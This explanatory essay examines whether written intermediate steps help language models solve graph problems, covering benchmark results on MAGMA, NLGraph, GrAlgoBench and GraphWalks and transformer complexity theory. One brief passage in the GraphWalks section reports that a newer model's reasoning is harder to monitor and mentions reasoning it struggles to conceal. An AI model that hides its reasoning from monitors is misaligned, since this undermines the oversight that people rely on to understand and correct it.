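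The printed Floyd-Warshall example is unusual in the opposite direction, because its graph has only one edge and so no distance can change. A typical 15-node graph in MAGMA has about 52 edges and 105 distances, and the final step is likely to shorten at least one of those distances.

Copying could therefore account for much of the final-answer accuracy on Dijkstra's algorithm but little of it on Prim's. Taylor and colleagues found similar results for the two, which is some evidence against copying as the main explanation. This evidence depends on what the Prim answers contain, which is unclear because the last step of the printed example adds two edges, while Prim's algorithm adds one at a time.

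For BFS and DFS, a model could succeed with an even simpler strategy, listing every node. When each pair of nodes has an even chance of an edge, most graphs are connected, meaning that some path joins any two nodes. This is true of 728 of the 1,024 graphs on five nodes (71%), 98% of random graphs on 10 nodes and 99.9% on 15. Every node in a connected graph is reachable, so most test graphs of a given size have the same correct final answer, and a model can give it without searching the graph. *GraphOmni* (2025), a later benchmark, criticises MAGMA for using small graphs with little variety in their structure.

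This could explain the BFS result more simply than Taylor and colleagues do. They suggest that BFS is simple enough for an input-output model to learn the intermediate steps without being trained on them. But a model that had only learned to list all the nodes would also do well on final answers at every size, leaving almost no room for steps to improve them. It would fail on intermediate steps, as the input-output models tended to do on DFS. Training on steps may even have hurt performance on DFS because a step-trained model has to determine when to output the full list, while an input-output model can always output it.

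A free-running test would avoid the problem of borrowed steps, and Podstawski later ran one with two smaller fine-tuned models. On Dijkstra's algorithm, the models chose 84% and 87% of single actions correctly when every earlier action was right, but reached the correct final distances in only 13% and 17% of complete runs. On Prim's algorithm, the better model's accuracy dropped from 94% to 41%. Accuracy on BFS and DFS fell by less than four points. The experiment differs from MAGMA in that a separate program updated the state after each action. Still, it suggests that teacher-forced scores are least informative for weighted algorithms, the same ones for which Taylor and colleagues report the largest benefits.

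### Differences between the two kinds of training

Another weakness of the comparison between input-output and step-trained models is that the two received different amounts of training. Each run yields one input-output example, a question and its final answer, but for the step format the researchers split each run into partial examples, about 3,000 in total from 1,000 runs. Step-trained models therefore saw more examples and more correct answers, and no control group received the same amount of other training. The figure of 3,000 is also puzzling, because three examples per run would suit a short BFS trace but not a run of Dijkstra's algorithm on 15 nodes.

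Taylor and colleagues also don't make clear what the input-output models saw in the test. If the prompt contained only the problem, these models had to do far more work to reach the final answer than the step-trained models did. If it also contained the correct earlier steps, they got a kind of prompt they hadn't been trained on. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate what a model learns from steps.

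Mean trajectory accuracy is an especially weak basis for comparison, because most steps in a long trace are intermediate ones, which only one group of models had practised. A large advantage for that group shows that models can learn to write intermediate states, but only final-answer accuracy can indicate whether this helps them reach the answer.

The main figures show the best-performing models, which can make a format look better than it is if one of its models happened to do well. The test sets are also small. With 125 test graphs and final-answer accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points in either direction, so modest differences at a single graph size could easily be due to chance.

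### Problems in the appendix

Taylor and colleagues refer readers to the appendix for the numbers behind their figures, but readers can't confirm the main results from its tables. Two of the three tables have the same values and the same caption, which describes accuracy on intermediate steps. The third gives mean trajectory accuracy. None gives final-answer accuracy, which readers would need to check the claim of better answers.

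The tables also have no rows for the format with hints, so only a figure and the accompanying text support the finding that hints hurt. The "Output Only" rows list Llama-Instruct twice, with different scores, and omit GPT-4o, so the tables cover only one of the two conditions in which the researchers tested GPT-4o.

The row labels also conflict with the text. Taylor and colleagues write that step-trained models vastly outperform input-output models on intermediate steps, but in the tables, rows labelled "Output Only" often match or beat rows labelled "Intermediate Steps" on this measure. The scores below are percentages for the base Llama model, with the labels as printed.

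| Algorithm and label | 5 nodes | 9 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra, Intermediate Steps | 81.70 | 57.41 | 0.00 | 53.76 | 52.93 | 49.33 | 49.34 |
| Dijkstra, Output Only | 86.00 | 0.00 | 55.74 | 43.67 | 53.28 | 53.26 | 49.47 |
| Prim, Intermediate Steps | 84.10 | 44.26 | 0.00 | 45.12 | 54.06 | 42.81 | 42.82 |
| Prim, Output Only | 87.60 | 0.00 | 51.71 | 56.60 | 58.23 | 56.18 | 56.18 |

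Either the labels or the claim must be wrong, and the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which. Floyd-Warshall traces all have the same length at a given graph size, so a reader could estimate that algorithm's missing final-answer scores by comparing the intermediate and trajectory tables, but the estimates would depend on the same doubtful labels.

At 10 nodes, three of the four models labelled as step-trained score exactly zero on all five algorithms, while Llama-Instruct scores between 42% and 74%. These three models do much better at 9 and 11 nodes, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the zeros. Failed training runs would fit this pattern, and so would missing results entered as zeros.

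The results for the largest graphs look unreliable too. Many scores for 20 and 50 nodes agree to within a few hundredths of a point. In the rows labelled as step-trained, 20.75% of Llama-Instruct's intermediate Floyd-Warshall answers are exactly right at both sizes, although a complete answer contains 190 distances for 20 nodes and 1,225 for 50. Its BFS score is 38.57% at 15, 20 and 50 nodes.

The test may also have used fewer graphs than the 112 described. The four Floyd-Warshall scores for step-trained models at five nodes are 43.33%, 68.00%, 64.67% and 53.33%, which correspond to 65, 102, 97 and 80 correct steps out of 150. Fifty graphs with three intermediate steps each would produce such scores, but 112 graphs would not. With 50 graphs, the margin of error for a final-answer accuracy near 50% would be about 14 points instead of about nine.

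Some statements about graph size also do not match the tables. Taylor and colleagues write that step-trained models improve on both intermediate and final steps of Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms as graphs get larger. But the scores in all eight corresponding rows for intermediate steps decline from 5 to 15 nodes, some steeply. Mistral's score on Prim's algorithm drops from 72% to 16%.

The *MAGMA* repository now points to an updated version, MAGMA_v2, but no corrected results appear to have been published. Until they are, the evidence for the reported gains consists of the figures and the researchers' description of them.

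## What happens when models write their own reasoning

MAGMA's step-trained models continued from correct steps that a program had written. A chatbot asked for the shortest route has to rely on steps it writes itself before answering. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Experiments since 2023 show that self-written reasoning can still raise final-answer accuracy a great deal, but the gain varies with the graph, the model and the scoring rule.

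### Prompting for reasoning in 2023

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, a benchmark of eight tasks on random graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. The main model tested was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in 2022, so the scores are outdated. But the design tests written steps more fairly than MAGMA does. For shortest paths, the researchers gave the same model the same problems with two different prompts. Both prompts put five solved examples before each problem, but one showed only the answers, while the other also showed the reasoning, which led the model to write out its own.

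An answer counted as an exact match if the path was valid and as short as possible. Partial credit was 1 for the shortest path, 1/2 for the second shortest, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The scores below are percentages.

| Prompt | Exact match, 5–10 nodes | Exact match, 11–20 nodes | Partial credit, 5–10 nodes | Partial credit, 11–20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 29.40 | 21.00 | 46.00 | 26.76 |
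| No examples, general request to reason | 8.89 | 7.50 | 62.39 | 43.95 |
| Examples with answers | 31.11 | 26.00 | 49.19 | 35.73 |
| Examples with reasoning | 63.89 | 29.50 | 76.84 | 35.79 |
| Examples with reasoning, vote among five replies | 68.89 | 29.00 | 80.25 | 38.47 |

On the smaller graphs, examples with reasoning raised the share of exact matches from 31% to 64%. On the larger ones, they added 3.5 points, or seven problems out of 200, which could easily be chance. Taking the most common answer from five replies helped a little on small graphs and not at all on larger ones, since voting can't correct the answer when most replies are wrong.

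With a general request to reason, exact matches on small graphs fell from 29% to 9%, but partial credit rose from 46% to 62%. Even if every other reply had given the second-shortest path, partial credit would have reached only 54%, so at least about a quarter of the replies must have contained a shortest path. Most of those were not counted as exact matches for some other reason, perhaps because the total length, which the task also asked for, was missing or wrong. On the larger graphs, this prompt earned more partial credit than any other. The conclusion that reasoning stops helping as graphs grow therefore depends on how such replies are scored.

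On other tasks, the effect of reasoning ranged from a large gain to a loss in accuracy. In one task, the model simulates a graph neural network by replacing each node's pair of numbers with the sum of its neighbours' pairs, for one or more rounds. It got none of these problems right when given an answer-only example, and 31% right when given an example that included reasoning. For detecting cycles, or closed loops, reasoning raised accuracy from 80% to 85% on the smallest graphs but lowered it from 61% to 53% on the largest, where guessing gives 50%.

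Reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on connectivity, the yes-or-no question of whether a path joins two nodes. The model may often have answered this without searching. Accuracy fell by more than 40% on two special types of graph, in which how often a node appears in the text is a misleading clue.

Chain-of-thought prompts generally lowered scores on two harder tasks: topological sorting, which means putting nodes in an order where every edge points forward, and maximum flow, which means finding the most that can pass through a network whose edges have limited capacities. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model failed to learn how to write correct intermediate steps. They also tried two instructions, one telling the model to construct the graph before solving the problem and one describing the algorithm's steps before the examples. These improved performance by 3.07% to 16.85%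 across several tasks and settings, but the model still could not solve the hardest problems.

### Larger graphs and models trained to reason

A year later, GraphArena raised the difficulty with real-world graphs of up to 50 nodes and NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm is fast on every input. It did not cover large reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought with checks, changes of plan and backtracking. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tests these models with GrAlgoBench, a benchmark of nine tasks in three groups.

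| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Enumeration | highest number of edges at any node; heaviest triangle; largest clique (a set of nodes that all have edges to one another) |
| Exploration | number of paths in a tree above a given weight; number of nodes at a given distance; diameter (the longest of all the shortest distances) |
| Intuition | largest k-core (a subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours); weight of a minimum spanning tree; node that can reach the fewest others within a distance limit |

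"Intuition" is a misleading name because the group covers greedy algorithms such as Dijkstra's and Prim's, which commit to the best available option at each step.

The 2,700 graphs come from real networks of co-authors, city streets, flight routes, Wikipedia links and encyclopedia facts. They have 8 to 160 nodes and are split into six size bands. Graphs in the largest band have 408 edges on average. The plan was to use 50 graphs for each task in each size band, but some tests seem to have used fewer, because many of the single-task scores, such as 0.57 and 0.93, are impossible with 50 graphs but could come from 30.

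GrAlgoBench scores only the final answer, which must match the reference exactly. Most models attempted each problem eight times, and a few expensive ones attempted it four times. The majority-vote score counts a problem as solved if the most common answer is right, while the any-correct score requires only one right answer. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt would have an any-correct score of 57% with eight attempts (1 − 0.9⁸) and 34% with four. Any-correct scores are therefore not comparable between models with different numbers of attempts.

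### Thinking switched on and off

Zhang and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) with "thinking" mode on and off. The table gives the models' majority-vote scores, averaged over the three groups of tasks.

| Nodes | 8B, thinking | 8B, no thinking | 32B, thinking | 32B, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 16–30 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
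| 31–50 | 0.63 (doubtful) | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 51–80 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| 81–120 | not given | not given | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The 8B model's score of 0.63 at 31 to 50 nodes is probably a copying error. The paper prints identical scores for both thinking models at that size, and those scores are consistent with the 32B model's results on single tasks, which average 0.64. If 0.63 were correct, the 8B model would also have lost almost nothing between the second and third size bands and then more than half its score in the next.

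In the other figures, the models score much higher with thinking on. The gap is widest on mid-sized graphs, at around 40 points, because the models can often handle small graphs without thinking and fail on large ones either way. With thinking on, the 8B model even outscored the 32B model with thinking off.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written steps. A model with thinking turned off can still show its work in its reply, and these replies must have contained steps, because the researchers found mistakes in how they carried out algorithms. Developers also train models specifically to use the thinking mode well. Finally, thinking produces much more text, with a cap of 32,768 tokens per reply, which gives the model room to recount, try another method and correct itself.

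On graphs of up to 50 nodes, more attempts alone can't make up for the lack of thinking. At 31 to 50 nodes, the 32B model without thinking got at least one of eight attempts right on 57% of problems, which is the score it would get if a perfect judge picked the best attempt. A majority vote among eight attempts with thinking got 63% right. This advantage disappears on larger graphs.

A model must also be able to carry out long reasoning to benefit from it. On the smallest graphs, four 7B models with reasoning training scored between 0.34 and 0.51, while Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training, scored 0.19. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, the four models scored 0.06 to 0.09 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.07. The "Thinking" version of the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.97 at this size, and the "Instruct" version scored 0.86, so a strong model can evidently do much of this work without a dedicated thinking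 mode.

### Where long reasoning breaks down

On graphs with 121 to 160 nodes, most of the tested models scored below 50%, and none averaged 50% or more on the majority vote. Scores varied greatly between groups of tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, scored 0.63 on enumeration, 0.37 on exploration and 0.08 on intuition.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are fairly good at systematic enumeration and poor at greedy algorithms. But answers to enumeration tasks are also easier to guess. The largest clique in a sparse graph usually has only a handful of nodes, so a model may guess its size correctly without checking every candidate. The total weight of a spanning tree is much harder to guess, and a single wrong edge usually changes it.

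Larger graphs require both more steps and more text. To separate the two, the researchers kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges and lengthened the node names, which increased the prompt from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. On the triangle task, accuracy for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 100% to 22%, although the algorithm needed no more steps.

But long names also leave less room for reasoning. Listing 80 nodes and 200 edges takes 480 names, so in the longest prompts each name must have been about 130 tokens long. If the usual cap on output applied, a model could write only about 250 names, too few to copy the edge list. The cap may therefore explain part of the drop, unless the model abbreviated the names.

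To find out why the models failed, the researchers collected replies with wrong answers, then had one language model divide them into sections and another, OpenAI's o3-mini, label the errors. They attribute the failures to faulty execution, weak memory and redundancy.

Faulty execution, such as updating the state wrongly or skipping nodes or edges, made up 35.3% of Qwen3-32B's labelled errors on exploration tasks and 48.6% on intuition tasks. Choosing a wrong or inefficient algorithm accounted for less than 6% in both groups. Memory errors, such as forgetting an edge or inventing one, made up just over 21%.

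Redundancy accounted for 37.7% of the labels on exploration tasks, but it probably doesn't belong in a list of errors. Repetition lengthens a reply and may confuse the model, but it isn't a mistake in itself. Without this category, faulty execution would make up more than half of the errors on these tasks.

One of Qwen3-32B's replies shows how a single omission can make the final answer wrong. The problem was to count the streets exactly four steps away from a given street in a network of 15 streets. The model ran breadth-first search correctly for three levels. It then left Cleveland Road out of its list of Ellison Road's neighbours, although the edge between them was the first one in the prompt. Cleveland Road was the only street at distance four, so the model answered 0 instead of 1.

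An adjacency list groups each node's connections together, while an edge list scatters them. Zhang and colleagues say that models do about equally well with either format. But in their test of Qwen3-32B on this task with 31 to 50 nodes, the majority vote was right on 66.7% of problems with an edge list and 100% with an adjacency list. The adjacency list didn't help with spanning trees, where the scores were 13.3% and 3.3%, respectively.

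The error labels aren't entirely reliable. In a condensed reply to a spanning-tree problem, Qwen3-32B adds eight edges of weight 1 and five of weight 2 and gives the total as 16 instead of 18. No label marks this error, although the model that condensed the reply may have introduced it.

The models' success with code is stronger evidence that execution is the main problem. Three models scored much higher when the researchers told them to write Python code and let a program run it. On spanning trees of 121 to 160 nodes, none of them solved any problems by reasoning in text. With code, the majority vote was right on 100% of problems for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84% for Qwen3-32B. The prompt allowed only Python code, so the models also had to copy the graph into the program. They can apparently reproduce hundreds of edges accurately when they don't have to update a long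 record at the same time.

### Checks that rarely find errors

Reasoning models often check their own work. Zhang and colleagues studied this in QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. They split its replies at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", then had a language model classify each segment. Checks took up a substantial share of the text, but on most tasks fewer than 30% of them found an earlier error. Most repeated earlier steps or added something irrelevant.

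The model usually stopped soon after it reached the right answer. In replies that contained the correct answer, the text up to and including its first statement made up at least 88% of the reply on average. Most of the unhelpful checking therefore happened before the model reached the answer.

The 30% figure may make the checks look worse than they are. The researchers' definition counts a check of a correct step as ineffective because there is no error to find. But they prompted the classifying model to judge by a looser standard, whether a segment effectively evaluated or verified the one before it, so it isn't clear which standard produced the figure. The share of actual errors that a later check caught would be more informative. Removing the checks in an experiment could also show whether accuracy depends on them.

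The reply about Ellison Road suggests one reason checks fail. Before giving its answer, the model tried to trace paths of length four, but it used its own incomplete list of connections, which confirmed its mistake. To find the missing street, it would have had to return to the edge list in the prompt.

### Newer models and GraphWalks

The models in GrAlgoBench date from 2024 and 2025, so today's best systems have different limits. GraphWalks, an OpenAI test, is a better guide to recent progress. It requires a model to search a graph that fills a very long prompt. In one part, the model has to run a breadth-first search, and in another, it has to find a node's parents, the nodes with an edge leading to it.

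The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's list that is correct) and recall (the share of the correct nodes that the model found). If the correct nodes are B and C and the model lists only B, precision is 100%, recall is 50% and F1 is 67%. An average F1 of 90% therefore doesn't mean that 90% of answers are entirely correct.

AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists breadth-first search scores for prompts under 128,000 tokens. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* covers longer prompts. Agentpedia reports more recent scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a technical report on Claude Mythos 5.

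| Prompt length in tokens | Scores on breadth-first search (%) |
|---|---|
| under 128,000 | o3 77.3; GPT-5 78.3; GPT-5.2 94 |
| over 128,000 | GPT-5.5 45.4; Claude Opus 4.6 61.5; Claude Mythos Preview 80.0 |
| 256,000 subset | Claude Opus 4.8 85.9; Claude Mythos 5 91.1 |
| 1 million subset | Claude Opus 4.8 68.1; Claude Mythos 5 79.4 |

On the shorter prompts, OpenAI's models improved from 77% to 94% between April and December 2025. Mythos 5 then reached 91% on 256,000-token prompts, which are about thirty times as long as the largest graphs in GrAlgoBench. Those graphs would need roughly 8,000 tokens, because they have about twice as many edges as an 80-node graph with short names, which took about 4,000. The comparison is loose, because F1 gives partial credit and breadth-first search is easier for models than spanning trees. Still, the collapse that GrAlgoBench reported above 120 nodes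 clearly doesn't happen in every model.

Length alone doesn't explain the errors that remain. In prompts of up to a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on finding parents and 79.4 on breadth-first search. A model can find a node's parents in one pass over the edges, whereas breadth-first search needs new lookups for every level, and each level depends on the one before.

There appear to be no published GraphWalks scores for the current leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Developers have moved on to other long-context tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores for MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one of several similar passages in a long text. Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only ProgramBench under long context. Near-perfect retrieval should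 reduce the kind of memory error Zhang and colleagues found, but MRCR doesn't measure how reliably a model carries out a traversal.

None of these newer results compares answers with and without written reasoning, so they can't show how much the models still depend on it. The models may be depending on it less. OpenAI reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, and says this is partly why its reasoning is harder to monitor. On complex tasks, though, Astra still seems to need reasoning that it struggles to conceal.

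## How written steps add sequential computation

Some computations are long chains in which each operation needs the previous result. A transformer, the neural network behind almost all current language models, can carry out only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it writes a token. Each token it writes lets it carry out that many more, so written steps can help even a perfectly trained model. Theorists have worked out how many steps certain graph problems need, but most of the impossibility theorems depend on unproven assumptions.

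### Layers and tokens

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes two operations in every layer. For each position, attention scores that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted sum of their vectors to the position's own vector, with the largest weights on the highest scores. The feed-forward operation transforms each position's vector without using any other. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token.

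Developers choose the number of layers, L, when they design a model. Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the MAGMA experiment, has 32. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer prompt adds computation but no layers. Layer 7 at one position can use only what layer 6 produced at the others. A chain of dependent operations that leads to the next token can therefore pass through at most L layers.

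Writing a token gets around this limit because the token produced by the last layer becomes an input to the first layer in the next pass. In a model with L layers, the last of T written tokens can therefore depend on a chain of L × T layers. The five-line Dijkstra trace for the worked example has about 65 tokens, counting each word, number and punctuation mark as one. With 32 layers, that allows a chain of about 2,080 layers.

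Each token carries little information to the next pass, though, at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Later passes can also read the vectors from earlier ones, but layer 7 still reads only the output of layer 6, so those vectors don't lengthen the chain of sequential steps. If a long computation needs an earlier result at the first layer, that result has to pass through the text.

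### One Dijkstra step, token by token

Suppose a model has written two rows of the worked example and must now write the third:

> after A: 0, 4, 1, ∞, ∞
>
> after C: 0, 3, 1, 9, ∞

A transformer could produce the next row like this:

1. It finds the nearest unprocessed node. The labels show that A and C are finished. Among the other entries in the last row (3 for B, 9 for D, ∞ for E), attention gives the highest score to the smallest, and the model writes "after B".
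2. For D's entry, it looks up the B it has just written, the edge B-D 5 in the prompt, and the distances 3 and 9 in the row above.
3. It adds 3 and 5, compares the sum with 9, and keeps the smaller number.
4. It writes 8. For E, it finds no edge from B, so it copies ∞.

Each token takes only a few dependent operations. Their number barely depends on the graph's size, because attention can compare one query with hundreds of edges at once. The model also chooses B only once, and every later entry can use that choice because it is written in the text.

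Without the written rows, the model would have to make every choice within a single pass. On a 50-node graph, Dijkstra's algorithm makes up to 49 choices before it finalizes the last node's distance. A 32-layer model that made one choice per layer would run out of layers.

### The complexity classes

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each compute a simple function of bits, such as AND, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each class below is the set of problems that a given kind of circuit or program can solve as the input grows. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

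| Class | Circuits or programs that define it | Example of a problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant depth, polynomial size, AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | does an edge join B and D? |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus gates that output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | is the number of ones in a list odd? |
| NC¹ | depth proportional to log n, at most two inputs per gate | running a machine with a fixed number of states |
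| L | programs whose working memory is proportional to log n | reachability in undirected graphs |
| NL | the same, but the program may guess, and succeeds if some sequence of guesses works | reachability in directed graphs |
| P | programs whose running time is polynomial | all five algorithms in MAGMA |

Each class contains the one above it. Directed reachability belongs to NL because a program can guess a path one node at a time and needs to remember only the current node and the number of moves so far. It is also NL-complete, so if a smaller class such as TC⁰ contained it, that class would contain all of NL. Undirected reachability is likewise L-complete.

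### How much a given number of steps adds

A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming it has a constant number of layers and uses numbers with about log n bits of precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof, which replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and then stacks the circuits. Since the number of layers doesn't grow with the input, neither does the total depth. If TC⁰ is smaller than NL, no such transformer can answer every question about directed reachability in one pass. *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes that the same holds for undirected graphs under the common conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain the complexity class L.

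*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how what a transformer can compute changes when it writes t(n) tokens before its answer, where n is the length of the input in tokens, not the number of nodes in the graph.

| Written tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| proportional to log n | nothing outside L, so not directed reachability unless L = NL |
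| proportional to n | any machine with a fixed number of states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| proportional to n² | directed reachability |
| any polynomial | exactly the problems in P |

Most of these results follow from one pair of inclusions:

> TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME\*(t² + n²)

CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, can solve in time proportional to t. The star means the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

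Merrill and Sabharwal prove the left-hand inclusion by showing that a transformer can simulate one move of a Turing machine with each token. The transformer has no tape, but it can reconstruct the symbol under the machine's head from the moves it has already written. It adds up the earlier movements to find where the head is, searches for the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. A model does much the same search when it looks for the most recent distance to D in its own trace.

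This construction requires an idealised transformer. Its attention weights the highest-scoring positions equally and ignores the rest, a position can't attend to itself, and layers can normalise a selected part of a vector instead of the whole vector. The right-hand inclusion doesn't depend on these assumptions.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter limit for the logarithmic case. They find that with about log n tokens, a transformer still solves only problems in TC⁰, because there are few enough possible chains for a circuit to test them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is the transformer's own choice. For example, with two possible tokens and an input of a million tokens, there are about a million chains of length 20. Merrill and Sabharwal hadn't identified any concrete reasoning problem that a logarithmic number of steps would help to solve.

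Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. Feng and colleagues' results also cover dynamic programming, which includes Floyd-Warshall. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), Li and colleagues (2024) proved that T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, even at constant precision. The model can write each gate's value as one token and look up the values that the next gate needs.

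Under Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds, even modest graphs can need millions of tokens. An 80-node graph in GrAlgoBench took about 4,000 tokens, and 4,000² is 16 million, about 500 times the benchmark's reply limit. But much of that length comes from imitating a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach stored information, so a trace of breadth-first search can be far shorter.

### Assumptions that remain unproved

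The result that transformers cannot solve connectivity when they answer immediately assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NL. Merrill and Sabharwal state this assumption in their footnotes, but their abstract calls the problem "provably unsolvable" for these transformers, which is too strong. Of the inclusions in the table of classes, theorists have proved only that of AC⁰ in TC⁰ to be strict. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

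Whether TC⁰ contains NL matters because the TC⁰ limit is nearly exact. Transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their vectors can grow polynomially in length with the input. If TC⁰ contains NL, some transformer with a constant number of layers could therefore answer reachability questions of any size without writing intermediate steps, though it might need to be impractically wide.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in his Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The proof concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary circuits. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) also treats P versus NP as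 open. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether TC⁰ and NL are equal, because both classes lie inside P.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a result without such assumptions for a weaker type of transformer, in which each position reads exactly one other position per attention operation. These models need a chain of length proportional to |E| log |V| to decide reachability, where |E| is the number of edges and |V| the number of nodes. With a small fixed vocabulary, each node's name takes about log |V| tokens, so the edge list is also about that long, and the chain must grow in proportion to the prompt.

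The proof turns parity, the question of whether a list contains an odd number of ones, into a graph problem. One way to do this is to draw two rows of nodes, "even so far" and "odd so far", with one column for each position in the list. A 0 adds edges that stay in the same row, while a 1 adds edges that switch rows. The "even" node at the start can reach the "odd" node at the end exactly when the number of ones is odd. Any chain that solves reachability on such graphs therefore also solves parity, which is hard for this type of transformer.

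The bound is tight, because a written breadth-first search of that length is enough. In an experiment on random directed acyclic graphs with 5 to 35 nodes, transformers trained with a scratchpad of this length reached perfect accuracy at every size. But the lower bound doesn't apply to ordinary language models. Their attention can average over many positions, which lets them count the ones in a list and so compute parity without a chain.

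### Repeated doubling

Breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm move through a graph a little at a time, but their final answers can be computed in fewer rounds. Suppose a table records, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of at most k edges joins them. Two such paths placed end to end give a path of at most 2k edges, so one round can double the table's range by recording that node i reaches node j if i reaches some node m and m reaches j. Starting from single edges, the range grows to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so a path of 32 edges takes five rounds instead of 32.

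The method also works for distances. In each round, every entry becomes the smallest sum over all possible midpoints:

> D(i,j) ← min over m of [ D(i,m) + D(m,j) ]

In the worked example, the row of distances from A changes as follows:

| Range | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 edges | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | ∞ |
| 4 edges | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 11 |

Two rounds give all the correct distances, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm processes five nodes, but each round takes more work. To find that E is 11 from A, the second round uses the distance from B to E, so the table must cover all pairs. With n nodes there are n³ combinations of start, midpoint and end, which is 125 for five nodes and 125,000 for fifty.

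Attention is well suited to this trade because it does a great deal of work in parallel. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) uses doubling to prove that a transformer can solve directed reachability without written steps if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. The construction works for a graph of n nodes in d layers whenever

> 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two extra layers are enough to double the number of nodes. With 32 layers the limit is 128 nodes, and with 60 layers it is about two million.

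Doubling is much less attractive when a model writes out its steps, because the trace is long. An undirected graph of 50 nodes has 1,225 pairs and needs up to six rounds, so a full trace contains up to 7,350 distances. A Dijkstra trace with one row per node contains 2,500. A model that writes its steps therefore does better with a sequential algorithm that has a small state, even though a parallel one is better when the model works internally.

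### Which graph tasks need steps

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford et al., 2024) sorts graph tasks into three groups by the size of transformer that can solve them in one pass.

| Group | Examples | Transformer needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | counting nodes, checking whether an edge exists | one layer |
| Parallelizable | connectivity | depth proportional to the logarithm of the input size, with few parameters |
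| Search | shortest path | similar constructions, but much larger networks |

Retrieval tasks don't need written steps, and connectivity doesn't need them until the graph is too large for the model's depth. Shortest paths run into limits sooner because they also require a much wider network, probably because there is more information to store. Connectivity can work with one group label per node, whereas doubling for shortest paths needs a distance for every pair of nodes.

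The way MAGMA phrases a task can change which group it belongs to. Dijkstra's algorithm and Floyd-Warshall both compute distances that doubling can find in a few rounds. Prim's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree one edge at a time, but Borůvka's algorithm adds the lightest outgoing edge of every separate piece at once, which at least halves the number of pieces in each round. For DFS, MAGMA asks for the set of reachable nodes, which is a connectivity problem. Finding the exact visiting order under a fixed rule for neighbours is P-complete, as John Reif proved in 1985, so a fast parallel algorithm for it would give one for every problem in P.

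Some experimental results fit this division. Claude Mythos 5 was much better at finding a node's parents, a retrieval task, than at breadth-first search. In the NLGraph experiments, written reasoning doubled accuracy on shortest paths in small graphs but hardly changed it on connectivity, though superficial clues may explain the connectivity result.

### What a transformer can express and what it learns

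The theorems establish whether suitable weights exist for a network, not whether training will find them. This distinction matters for MAGMA, whose graphs have at most 50 nodes. By the formula in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 30 layers are enough for reachability at that size, and the four small models had about 32. So if a model fails to find a connected component in these graphs without written steps, lack of depth alone can't explain the failure.

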